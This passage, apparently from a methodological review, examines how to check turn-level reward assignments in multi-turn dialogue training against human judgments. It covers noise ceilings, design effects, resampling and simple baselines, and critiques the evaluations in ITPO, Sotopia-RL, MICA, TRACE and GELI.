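| Good conversation: credit | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Bad conversation: human rating | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad conversation: credit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

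Within each conversation, the method gives more credit to the worse turns, and the correlation is −1. Over all eight turns, the correlation is 0.91. Giving every turn in a conversation an equal share of the credit would raise it to 0.95, without distinguishing any two turns in the same conversation. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes many such cases, in which a relationship in a whole population reverses inside its subgroups.

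For example, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined a program that scored machine translations from the original sentence alone, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Because some sentences are harder to translate than others, its pooled correlation with expert scores was still 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26 programs. The average of the correlations calculated separately for each sentence was 0.000.

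The simplest remedy is to average one correlation per conversation, but a correlation over four or five turns is unstable. If every turn but one is perfect and the exception has a trivial flaw, that flaw determines the result. DiIanni and Deutsch therefore take the difference in score for every pair within a group, pool those differences over all groups, and calculate one ordinary (Pearson) correlation. This method gives large differences more weight and avoids comparisons across groups, but it is sensitive to a single extreme score.

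*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a method from psychology that gives nearly the same result as correlating pairwise differences. It removes the differences between individuals before measuring how two quantities vary together within each individual. For conversations, this means subtracting each conversation's average rating from its ratings and its average credit from its credits. If every conversation has the same number of labelled turns, the two methods give identical results. A generous reader or a high label shifts all the turns of a conversation together, so neither affects the correlation.

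Pooling pairs from all conversations gives more weight to those with more labelled turns, since ten labelled turns form 45 pairs and four form only six. To weight conversations equally, the researcher can instead compute pairwise accuracy for each conversation and average the results.

### What a method has to beat

The method's agreement with readers should also be compared with that of simple baselines that don't use the content of the turns. Ranking turns at random gives the chance level of agreement for the actual conversation lengths and number of ties. A position-only baseline scores each turn only by its place in the conversation. It should be the strongest such rule available, such as the average human rating at each position in the tuning conversations. This baseline may agree with readers quite often if agents usually open with a routine question and end by solving the problem.

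The comparison should include a baseline that scores turns by length alone. Implicit process rewards sum a value over every token, so a long turn can get a large total, positive or negative, just from its length. Readers may also favour longer turns because these tend to contain the substance of an answer. The method's scores could then agree with the readers' judgments even if the method had learned nothing about quality.

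The last comparison is with a general language model that reads the conversation and answers the same question as the readers, with the same facts and without the final score. If the model agrees with people more closely than the redistribution method does, the method may still be worth using, but only because it is cheaper to run. Wang and colleagues argue that calling an outside judge during training is too slow. They compared their method with random choice and with a general model, but not with a rule based on position or length.

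Each baseline should judge the same turns as the method, and the comparison should use the difference between their scores on each decision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for comparing language models. Suppose a method agrees with readers on 216 of 288 independent decisions (75%) and a position rule agrees on 187 (65%). If only the method agreed with readers on 60 decisions and only the rule did on 31, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of 6.4 points. Treating the two percentages as coming from separate samples would give a margin of 7.4 points.

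### The noise ceiling

People disagree about turns, so even a method that knew the true quality of every turn would miss some of their labels. The noise ceiling is the score that such a method would get. It depends on how closely readers agree and on how many of them rated each turn. If the ratings of two single readers correlate at $\rho$, the average of $n$ readers has the reliability

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

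which is the correlation to expect between that average and the average of $n$ other readers. A perfect method correlates with the average at $\sqrt{\rho_n}$. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models with human judgments of meaning, uses this square root as its ceiling. With $\rho=0.4$, the ceiling is 0.63 for one reader per turn, 0.82 for three and 0.88 for five.

These figures are well above 0.4, so a method can agree with the average reader better than two readers agree with each other and still have plenty of room to improve. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes this point about computer grading, where researchers have often treated the agreement between two human graders as the limit.

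The formula assumes the same number of ratings for every turn and equal disagreement on all of them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. If $m_i$ readers rated turn $i$, $s_i^2$ is the variance of their ratings, and $\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)$ is the variance of the average ratings over all $N$ turns, the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2/m_i}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)}}$$

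Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with three ratings each. In his example, a program that predicts the sound quality of speech correlated at 0.873 with listeners' ratings on all recordings, where the ceiling set by noise in the ratings was 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701. The drop in correlation came partly from noisy ratings and partly from a weakness in the program.

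Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, known as the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be with perfectly reliable labels. For example, a correlation of 0.45 under a ceiling of 0.82 becomes 0.55. The corrected figure should appear alongside the raw one, because a small study estimates the ceiling poorly and can even produce corrected values above 1. The correction also adjusts only for disagreement among raters, so it can't fix an error they all make, such as overlooking the wrong fee in the flight conversation.

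A ceiling must use the same grouping as the score it limits. Readers may agree strongly about which conversations went badly but hardly at all about which turn caused the problem, and a ceiling calculated over pooled turns would then be far too high for a score calculated within conversations. A practical alternative is to leave out one reader at a time and compare how that reader orders the turns in each conversation with the others' average. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses such a leave-one-out figure alongside a theoretical ceiling. The leave-one-out figure shows how well one more human reader would do, and a perfect method would score higher.

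The arithmetic is different for choices between two turns. Suppose three readers each independently pick the better turn 80% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is right about 90% of the time, so a perfect method would agree with it on about 90% of pairs. A method that agrees with the majority on 75% of pairs is right on about 82% of them. Any such calculation needs the individual votes, so researchers who settle disagreements by discussion should save the original votes first.

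The method's credits may be noisy too, since training it again from a different random start can change them. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), on networks that judge whether images look authentic, trains ten versions of each network and measures how closely their scores correlate. The adjusted ceiling is the square root of the product of the human reliability and the model's reliability. With three readers whose average has a reliability of 0.67, and training runs that correlate at 0.8, the ceiling falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

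### How many decisions

Suppose a researcher expects a method to match readers on about 75% of decisions and wants a 95% confidence interval of 5 points either way. A decision here is one choice by the readers that the method can match or miss, such as the best turn in a conversation. If all decisions are independent, the number needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.75\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx288$$

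where $p$ is the expected agreement and $d$ the margin. A margin of 10 points would take only 72 decisions. Stevenson warns that some formulas and programs expect a relative margin. Five per cent of 75% is 3.75 points, and entering the margin that way would raise the requirement to 512.

Decisions from the same conversation are rarely independent. A confusing conversation may lead the method astray on both its best and its worst turn. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the number of decisions needed. With $b$ decisions per conversation and a correlation of $\rho_c$ between their results, it is

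$$1+(b-1)\rho_c$$

Two decisions per conversation that correlate at 0.3 give a design effect of 1.3 and raise the requirement from 288 to about 375 decisions. With the same correlation, adding more decisions per conversation soon brings little benefit:

| Decisions per conversation | Design effect | Decisions needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 288 | 288 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 375 | 188 |
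| 5 | 2.2 | 634 | 127 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,066 | 107 |

Going from two decisions per conversation to ten almost triples the labelling but reduces the number of conversations needed by less than half. If finding and reading a conversation takes most of the effort, five decisions may still be the better choice. With two decisions and three readers per conversation, the study needs 564 readings in total, counting each time one person reads one conversation.

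The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot study should replace it. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20 but vary widely, and its figures are for students in teaching groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error, which sets the width of the confidence interval.

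Counting pairs of turns is especially misleading. Four labelled turns produce six pairs, but each turn appears in three of them, so one odd rating can change three results. A study with 50 such conversations has 300 pairs but far fewer than 300 independent decisions.

An agreement rate estimated from a small number of decisions has a wide margin of error. Wang and colleagues found about 75% agreement over 64 decisions from 32 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points even if all 64 decisions were independent.

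### Resampling whole conversations

The formula above works for a simple percentage. For a rank correlation or a corrected score, it is easier to estimate the uncertainty by resampling (bootstrapping). A program draws 188 conversations at random from a test set of 188, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the agreement score from all the labelled turns in the drawn conversations, including repeats. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

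Drawing single turns instead of whole conversations would treat related labels as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow. To compare a method with a baseline, the program scores both on each draw and records the difference. It can also recalculate the noise ceiling on each draw, so that the interval for a corrected correlation includes the uncertainty of the correction.

Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a conversation. Wang and colleagues took their test conversations from a set with eight conversations for each of 50 prompts. Conversations that begin with the same prompt may share difficulties, so the program should draw prompts and keep all the conversations from each one together. If one person supplied several conversations, it should draw by person.

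Resampling can't make up for a small number of conversations. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for grouping. With fewer groups, these errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas for confidence intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. With 30 conversations, even a carefully calculated interval may be too narrow, and labelling more turns in the same conversations won't help much.

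## Do inferred rewards pick the turns that people pick?

Wang and colleagues compared inferred turn rewards with the judgments of three human experts. Their method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), trains a language model on the scores of whole conversations and adds up its log-ratios over each turn to get that turn's reward. The normalised version matched the experts on 48 of 64 choices, where random guessing would match about 16. The rewards clearly carry some information about individual turns. It is less clear what that information is, because a rule based only on turn number might also have scored well, and the experts judged something other than a turn's effect on the outcome.

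### Three experts and 32 simulated conversations

In the main experiments, a small language model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) plays the assistant and a larger model from the same family plays the user. The assistant tutors a student in mathematics, drafts a document or advises a patient, for at most five or six turns. The conversation-level label depends on the task. In tutoring, a language model checks the final answer. In writing, the BLEU score measures how many word sequences the final draft shares with a target document. In the medical task, a language model compares the diagnosis and advice with a reference.

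For the test, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 conversations from a fixed set of 400. The three experts independently picked the best and worst turn in each, judging by response quality, and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The method therefore has two choices to match in each conversation.

| | Matches out of 64 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16 (expected) | 25% | |
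| ITPO | 47 | 73% | 62–83% |
| Normalised ITPO | 48 | 75% | 63–84% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general language model | 58 | 91% | 81–96% |

The intervals treat the 64 choices as independent, which they probably aren't. Wang and colleagues print four of the 32 conversations in full, with the experts' reasons. All four begin with the same writing prompt, and two are labeled low-performing and two high-performing. A simple random draw would include four conversations from one prompt only about one time in ten, so the study may have sampled conversations by prompt. If the other 28 conversations follow the same pattern, the study covers only eight prompts, with eight choices on each.

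If the results for choices on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.1, and the 64 choices would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones. The interval for normalised ITPO would then be about 56% to 94%. Even the lower end is more than twice the chance level, so the finding that ITPO beats random choice would still hold.

The table can't show whether normalisation helps. The two versions differ by a single match, which must come from differences between the two training runs, because normalisation never changes the order of the turns in a conversation. Suppose the raw rewards in the flight conversation were 0.2, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5. With the temperature of 0.4 that Wang and colleagues used, normalisation would divide the label of 4 into 0.44, 2.53, 0.10 and 0.93. Turn 2 is still highest and turn 3 still lowest.

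For the same reason, the experts' choices don't test the size of the rewards. A method that gave the four turns 1.00, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.01 could match the experts' best and worst turns as well as one with larger differences, but the agent would learn almost nothing from such small differences.

Gemini's score shows that the experts' choices can be predicted well over 75% of the time. Gemini missed six choices and normalised ITPO missed 16. Even if they never missed the same one, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, and any overlap would make chance a less likely explanation. If Gemini saw the target documents, part of its lead comes from information that the reward model didn't have. The comparison also leaves out the smaller language model that the training experiments test against ITPO as a source of rewards. That model is a more practical alternative than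 Gemini, so its agreement with the experts would be worth knowing.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed before adjudication, so nobody can calculate a noise ceiling from the published figures. They also combine the matches for best and worst turns into one total, 48. The method could have found all 32 worst turns and only half of the best ones, or the reverse. An agent trained on rewards that find every worst turn would get reliable warnings about its mistakes, but it might keep repeating them if the rewards missed half of the worst turns.

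### What the experts compared the drafts with

The four printed conversations all start with a request for an article about a partnership between two blockchain projects. The simulated user works from a summary of the target document and reveals details gradually. The assistant sees neither the summary nor the document. In their notes, the experts compare each draft with the target document, which is a different standard from turn quality, meaning how good a message is in its context.

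In three of the four conversations, the experts named turn 1 as the worst, each time partly because the draft didn't mention a particular company. The user first brought up that company in the next message, so the assistant could not have included it. The experts also found real errors in these drafts, such as a false description of one of the partners, but a reader who knew only the conversation up to that point would have had fewer objections.

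The experts' judgments and the training label share a reference, since BLEU compares the final draft with the same target document. Their agreement with the inferred rewards is still informative, because the reward model has access to neither the target document nor the experts' choices and must score each draft from the conversation. The result suggests that ITPO learned to recognise drafts that resemble what the user wants. It is weaker evidence of how ITPO would compare with readers who judged the writing on its merits.

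A turn's quality can also differ from its contribution to the writing score, which depends on the document at the end of the conversation. A poor third draft may not lower the score if the fourth replaces it, and a bad first draft can even raise it by prompting a useful correction. In one of the high-performing conversations, the user responded to the first draft by pointing out a mix-up and naming the missing subjects. The experts called that draft the worst turn, and it probably was the worst piece of writing. Finding out whether it hurt the outcome would require continuing the conversation repeatedly from just before the draft and from just after it.

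Forcing the experts to pick a best turn also adds some noise. In one low-performing conversation, they picked turn 2 as the best of four flawed drafts because its errors were the mildest. A method that prefers another of those drafts does little harm, but the miss counts as much as giving the highest reward to a disastrous turn.

### A rule that never reads the conversation

Turn position is also a concern in the printed examples. The worst turn is turn 1 in three conversations and turn 3 in the fourth. The best turn is turn 2 in both low-performing conversations and turn 4 in one of the high-performing ones. Always picking turn 2 as best and turn 1 as worst would match at least five of these eight choices, compared with two expected by chance.

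This rule fits the examples because it was made from them, and four conversations on one prompt are weak evidence about the other 28. But the simulation's instructions tell the user to be vague at the start and let the assistant ask for details, so first drafts are likely to be the furthest from the target document, whatever the prompt.

In tutoring, the pattern may be reversed. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a tutoring conversation in which turn 1 consistently receives the highest reward after the first 20 training steps. They take this as a sign that the reward reflects the value of clearing up ambiguity early. That may well be right, since the student in these conversations withholds part of the problem. But if asking for the missing part is usually the best move in tutoring and the first draft is usually the worst move in writing, a rule based only on the task and the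 turn number could often match the experts, and so could a reward model that had learned such a rule.

Length could have a similar effect, because the user in the printed conversations keeps asking for more detail and the drafts often get longer with each turn. Wang and colleagues conclude from the margin over random choice that the reward captures meaningful preferences, but without a baseline for position or length, they can't rule out these simpler explanations.

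With 64 choices, even a fairly good position rule would be hard to distinguish from the method. Suppose the rule matched 40 choices and normalised ITPO matched 48, with ITPO alone correct on 16 and the rule alone correct on eight. ITPO's advantage would be 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 14.7 points. Distinguishing them would take a larger sample, but tallying the positions of the 64 chosen turns would already show how serious the problem is, without any new labels.

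### Rewards that settle down early

Wang and colleagues offer two more kinds of evidence for their rewards, neither of which uses human labels. They recalculated the turn rewards for the 400 conversations throughout training and compared them with the average over the last 70 training steps. The ranking of turns settled early and stayed close to its final form. The two versions of ITPO also ranked turns similarly, although they were trained in separate runs with different random starts. Wang and colleagues infer that both learned the same underlying signal.

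They probably had, but the signal could be poor. A rule that always gives turn 1 the highest reward is perfectly stable, and two copies of it agree completely. Stability does rule out one kind of failure, because a ranking that keeps changing on the same conversations can't be right at every step. The rewards for single tokens took much longer to settle. Adding up the token rewards in each turn removes much of this noise, but it doesn't show that the remaining ranking is correct.

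The other check compared each conversation's summed reward with its actual outcome. Among conversations that began with the same prompt, Kendall's tau between the two was about 0.5 to 0.75. If there are no ties, that means ITPO put 75% to 88% of pairs of conversations in the right order. This is a good result for a reward model trained only on outcomes, but it doesn't show whether ITPO divides each total correctly among the turns. A competing method that uses the token rewards separately reached the same range, so the totals give no reason to prefer ITPO to the method it was meant to improve on.

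### When language models check one another

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, checked turn credit by asking whether different language models would assign it in the same way. They train agents for simulated social tasks, such as negotiating a price or persuading a friend. Two agents with private goals talk to each other, and the language model GPT-4o then scores how far the trained agent achieved its goal. GPT-4o also reads the whole conversation and gives each of the agent's messages an attribution score $A_t$ between 0 and 1. The credit is the product of this score and the conversation's score $G$:

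$$r_t = G\cdot A_t$$

The credits don't have to add up to $G$. If GPT-4o gave the turns of the flight conversation attribution scores of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, their credits would be 2, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to twice $G$. The lowest possible credit is zero, so the method can't penalize the turn with the wrong fee. In the full method, Yu and colleagues also apply this procedure to the agent's success at building a relationship and at gaining knowledge, then rescale the three sets of credits and average them. A smaller model then learns to predict each turn's average credit from the conversation up to that turn.

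When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with other language models, the labels for individual messages correlated above 0.7 between models. They conclude that language models can assign credit reliably after reading the whole conversation, and that the task doesn't require the strongest models. This is good evidence of reliability in the narrow sense of agreement between models. A team that can't afford GPT-4o would get broadly similar labels from a cheaper model.

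Agreement between models is poor evidence that their labels are right. The models are given similar instructions and the conversation's outcome, and were trained on overlapping text, so they may make the same mistakes. For example, they might all credit the closing message for a deal that an earlier concession had secured. If two models' labels correlate at 0.7 with each other and both have the same correlation with human labels, that correlation could mathematically be anything from −0.92 to 0.92.

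If the correlation covers finished rewards from many conversations, the shared conversation score $G$ may increase it slightly. Suppose two models chose attribution scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 at random, and the conversation scores had an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying both models' attribution scores by the same conversation scores would still give their rewards a correlation of about 0.10. That is far below 0.7, so the models must mostly agree on the attribution itself. This effect is another reason to compare turns only within a conversation, where $G$ is the same for every turn and does not affect the ranking.

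Yu and colleagues also asked people to score how well agents had achieved their goals. These scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.87, depending on which of three trained agents took part. The correlations support using GPT-4o to judge whole conversations, and so support $G$, but a method could still divide a sound score badly among the messages. An appendix to the paper reports a separate human evaluation of the rewards for single messages, which tests the division more directly than either set of correlations.

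The tasks in *Sotopia-RL* also show why copying the ITPO protocol would be a mistake here. In a negotiation, a misleading claim may secure a better price. Yu and colleagues use this example to explain why the quality of a message often doesn't match the success of the conversation. GPT-4o assigns credit knowing the outcome, so it may reward the claim. An expert asked about quality may call it the worst turn, and both could be right. The human labels here would have to measure each turn's contribution to the outcome instead of its quality.

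The smaller model, like the one that imitates o3-mini, needs its own comparison with the same labels. If GPT-4o's credits agreed well with the labels but the smaller model's predictions did not, the smaller model would need better training or more conversations. If neither agreed well, the attribution itself would need work.

### Credit for changing the user's state

In *MICA*, the method for emotional-support dialogue, a human comparison would have to test something else, because no conversation-level label is divided. After each reply, a language model estimates how far the reply met the user's need for three kinds of empathy: understanding the situation, sharing the feeling and encouraging action. These estimates update three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, that describe what the user still needs. The distance from zero is

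$$\phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

and the immediate reward for a reply is the drop in this distance, $\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t$. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 2, 0), the distance falls from 5 to about 3.6 and the reward is about 1.4.

*MICA* uses the drop in distance because the distance itself depends mostly on earlier turns. If replies were scored by distance, a weak reply to a user who already feels supported would score well, and an excellent reply to a distressed user would score badly. Using the drop reduces this problem but limits a reply's reward to the distance that remains. With a distance of 0.5 left, the best possible reply gets 0.5, while a mediocre one earlier in the conversation might get 1.4.

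Human quality ratings could therefore disagree with the rewards even if the language model had estimated every change correctly. A fairer test would ask raters how much each reply changed the user's state, or ask them to estimate that state before and after the reply. The second version would have the same problem as running scores in spoken dialogue, where raters agreed much less than on single responses. The training set-up also replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores replies in the original benchmark, with a cheaper model whose preferences differ slightly, so a human check of one model wouldn't automatically apply to the other.

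### The decisive step in a search

Agents that search the web offer a clearer target than conversations do, because the correct answer is often known. *TRACE* uses that answer to assign credit to each tool call, such as a search or the opening of a page. A frozen copy of the original language model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. It falls as the answer becomes easier to predict. The basic credit for the next call is

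$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Using the ratio gives late progress a larger reward than an equal reduction in $d$ earlier on. Ignoring the constant, a call that reduces $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a reward of 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets 0.02. People might define progress differently, and could reasonably think that an early call that narrowed a hopeless search deserved more than a late one that confirmed a likely answer.

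The hardest cases are those where one call depends on another. A search may return a list of links without making the answer any easier to predict. The agent then opens a link to a page that contains the evidence, and the probability of the answer jumps. Basic credit goes almost entirely to opening the page, but someone asked to mark the decisive step might choose the search, because without it the agent would have had no page to open.

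*TRACE* deals with this by averaging each call's credit with that of the next few calls, giving later ones less weight. The search's credit then depends on how many calls are averaged. If the search earns 0 and opening the page earns 0.69, averaging the two with equal weights would give the search about 0.35, while counting only the search itself would leave it at 0.

Human labels could help choose between these settings if the question is specific enough. People asked which call found the answer would pick the opened page, but people asked which call the agent could least do without might pick the search. The same difficulty arises in the flight conversation, where the prediction differences gave no credit to the question about the booking, although the agent needed the answer to find the flight.

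## What can be tested when no turn has been labelled?

Most collections of conversations contain no ratings of single turns, but many record how people reacted as they talked. For example, a listener may smile or look away, and a user may thank the agent, repeat the request or leave. An indirect check compares the credit given to a turn with the reaction to it. This costs much less than a panel of readers and can cover every turn, but the reaction may be a poor sign of how much credit the turn deserved.

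### Ratings and faces in video calls

Lee and colleagues ran an indirect check on CANDOR's recorded video conversations, which participants rated from 0 to 100. The reward models learned from 500 conversations and were tested on 50 others with two measures. One is the squared error between the rating and the sum of the turn rewards. The other uses the listener's face. A program classified facial expressions in two-second windows, and only happiness, about 40% of the samples, counted as positive. The measure is the difference in average reward between turns that met a happy face and all other turns:

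$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid\text{happy face}]-\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid\text{any other face}]$$

| Reward model | Squared error of the total | Mean reward, happy face | Mean reward, other face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for every conversation | 245 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0 |
| IRCR (equal shares) | 394 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.410 | 0.407 | 0.003 |
| RRD | 172 | 0.474 | 0.468 | 0.007 |
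| Trained on faces only | 1,546 | 0.455 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| IRCR plus faces | 723 | 0.752 | 0.361 | 0.392 |
| RRD plus faces (GELI) | 177 | 0.507 | 0.444 | 0.063 |
| Human raters reading the text | | 0.607 | 0.52 | 0.087 |

Of the three redistribution methods, only RRD predicts the rating better than always guessing the average. Its typical error is 13 points, compared with 16 for the guess. Equal shares add up exactly to a known rating, but here a network has to predict the shares for conversations whose ratings it wasn't given, and it does worse than the guess. There is also little variation to predict, since 77% of the ratings are above 70.

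RRD beats the guess by 73 squared points in a single training run. If the errors are roughly normal, an average of 50 squared errors of this size has a margin of error of nearly 70. Scoring both on the same conversations makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but 50 conversations is still a small sample.

On the second measure, RRD hardly distinguishes the two kinds of turn. The difference between them is 0.007. With about 8,000 turns in the test conversations, the margin of error is also about 0.007 even if all the turns are independent, so the true difference could be zero.

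### Why RRD's rewards are so flat

Lee and colleagues observe that RRD's predictions vary little, often "converging to the mean". Its rewards have a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.078 when training includes faces. An average conversation has 159 turns, so a model can fit the total by giving every turn about 0.46 points.

The variance penalty in RRD's loss also favours flat rewards. If the method samples $K$ of $T$ turns and the rewards within the conversation have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected penalty is

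$$\frac{T^2}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K}{T}\Big)\sigma^2$$

With 160 turns and samples of 32, the penalty is 640 times the variance. If the reported variances describe the spread within conversations, the penalty for RRD's rewards is about 15 squared points. It would rise to about 50 if RRD's rewards were spread as widely as GELI's, which is large compared with a total error of 172.

The penalty can't be the main reason RRD misses the faces, though. Lee and colleagues also trained a version with samples of 160 turns, about the length of an average conversation. Samples that long remove most of the penalty, but this version's difference was only 0.008.

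Flat rewards alone don't explain the result either. RRD's rewards have a variance of 0.023, so their standard deviation is 0.15, about a third of the average reward, and some turns get noticeably more than others. Scaling these rewards to vary as much as GELI's would multiply the difference by 1.8, to only 0.013, so the variation in RRD's rewards has little to do with the listener's face.

A question that made the listener think may have improved the conversation, and so its final rating, without producing a smile. The small difference would count more heavily against RRD if happy faces were known to mark the turns that raised the rating, but Lee and colleagues call the relationship between the two signals "understudied". A simple test would be to check whether people who smiled more during a conversation also rated it higher.

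### What the faces measure

A smile is closest to momentary satisfaction. In the flight conversation, the customer would probably smile at turn 2, which finds the right flight, and at turn 3, which states a fee that is too low, but not at turn 4, which corrects it.

| Allocation | Mean credit, turns 2 and 3 | Mean credit, turns 1 and 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
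| Rises with position (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the content (0, 4, −1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follows the smiles (0, 2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The measure correctly ranks the allocation that follows the content above the equal and rising allocations, but it ranks the one that rewards the wrong fee highest. Faces can also mislead because people smile out of politeness or at their own jokes, and someone talking about an illness may feel understood without smiling.

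The row for human raters is evidence that the listeners' faces are somewhat related to what was said. Lee and colleagues showed people the text of a conversation and the speaker's next utterance, and asked whether the utterance would give the listener a positive feeling. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.607 when the listener's face had been happy and 0.52 when it had not. This difference of 0.087, with a reported uncertainty of 0.05, is statistically significant but small. Readers expected a good reaction to about half of the turns that didn't get a happy face.

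That result supports the proxy equally for every method in the table, so it doesn't show that any particular method's credit is right. The raters' answers could have provided a more direct test, because they are human judgments of individual turns. Correlating each method's credit with the answers on the same turns would have shown whether the two agree, without using the face as a proxy.

The human difference of 0.087 can't be compared directly with the reward models' differences, because the scores are on different scales. The raters gave a yes-or-no judgment, while the models divide up to 100 points among all the turns. Doubling all of a model's rewards would double its difference without changing the order of any two turns. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores puts them on a common scale. RRD's difference is then about 0.05 standard deviations and GELI's about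 0.23. The human difference is about 0.18 if each score is a single yes or no, and larger if the scores are averages over several raters. GELI may therefore be as good as the raters or better, although it looks somewhat worse in the table.

That wouldn't make GELI's credit as good as human judgment, because GELI learned from faces. Its training loss combines the squared error of the total with the squared gap between each reward and a target, which is 1 for a happy face and 0 for any other. The test conversations are new, so the difference of 0.063 shows that GELI can partly predict from text when a listener will look happy. But a method trained to predict faces will do well on a test that uses faces, whatever the turns contributed to the rating. IRCR combined with faces has the largest difference in the table, 0.392, but predicts the ratings much worse than guessing. An independent test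 of GELI would need a signal left out of its training, such as the listener's voice or turn ratings.

The formula also pools the turns of all conversations, which can make even equal shares look informative. Suppose two conversations have 160 turns each. In the first, the listener smiles at 60% of the turns and gives a rating of 90. In the second, the listener smiles at 20% and gives a rating of 60. Dividing each rating equally among the turns gives about 0.56 points per turn in the first conversation and 0.38 in the second. The average reward is then 0.52 for turns with a smile and 0.44 for the rest. This difference of 0.08 is larger than GELI's, but it would be zero if calculated within each conversation.

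### A language model that already has the total

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* applies the same two measures to LLM-GELI. In this method, o3-mini divides the rating among one speaker's utterances, and a smaller model is trained to reproduce that division.

| LLM-GELI version | Squared error of the total | Difference between happy and other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 25.0 | −0.001 |
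| With descriptions of face, gaze and voice | 24.3 | 0.012 |

The paper takes the low total error as a sign of more accurate reward decomposition. But o3-mini was given the rating and told to match it, so if the figure of 25 describes o3-mini's own division, it measures only how well the model followed that instruction.

The formula in the paper defines the error for the smaller model, which sees only the text. If the 25 belongs to that model, the result is much more impressive, because the model would be predicting the ratings of new conversations to within about five points, compared with 13 for RRD, which is trained directly on the totals. Even then, the result would only measure how well the model predicts totals. The text-only version has the second-best total error of all the methods in either paper, yet it cannot separate turns by the listener's face.

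The comparison with the older methods is also loose. The later paper reports exactly the same results for them as the earlier paper, although the earlier test used 50 conversations and the later one used 40. The older figures were probably copied from the earlier paper, which would mean that the older and newer methods were scored on different sets of conversations.

The face measure isn't an independent check on the version with descriptions of the listener, because the prompt gives o3-mini estimates of the listener's emotions, including happiness. A positive difference partly reflects that information. The paper describes 0.012 as "non-trivial" and notes that it exceeds the figures for RRD, RUDDER and IRCR, the highest of which is 0.008. The figures come from single runs. It is also unclear how the scales compare, because o3-mini divides the rating among only one speaker's utterances, which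 may make the average reward larger.

In one of the paper's examples, a speaker asks, "are you done with school? have you finished college?" The text-only version gives the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, while the version with the listener's reactions gives it a clearly negative one. The paper suggests that the listener may have felt uncomfortable, which is plausible and would be a good reason to give the question less credit. But the listener might instead have been trying to remember something, and only the listener could say which it was.

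### The user's next message

A text-based agent cannot see a user smile, so the closest equivalent is what the user writes next. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* used signals including whether the user replied, how long the reply was and whether its tone was positive. The paper calls these "coarse proxy" measures, and its classifiers performed poorly on very short replies. An earlier paper, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared similar signals with explicit votes and found that laughter and positive sentiment in users' messages correlated with upvotes and downvotes. Comparing a reaction with explicit votes is a sensible first step before using it to check turn credit.

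In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) turn the user's next message into a training signal for customer-service agents. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), scores each user reaction and applies that score to everything the agent did since the user's previous message. It adds these scores to the reward for completing the task, rather than dividing a conversation-level label. The same reactions could serve as a reference for checking a redistribution method.

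A language model plays the user and privately labels each of its replies with a strategy. FACA gives +1 when the user confirms a proposal, supplies a requested detail or closes the conversation. It gives 0 for vague replies and −1 for requests for clarification, challenges to a solution and changes of mind. Zhao and colleagues describe these scores as signs of progress or friction, and explicitly not as measures of sentiment or correctness.

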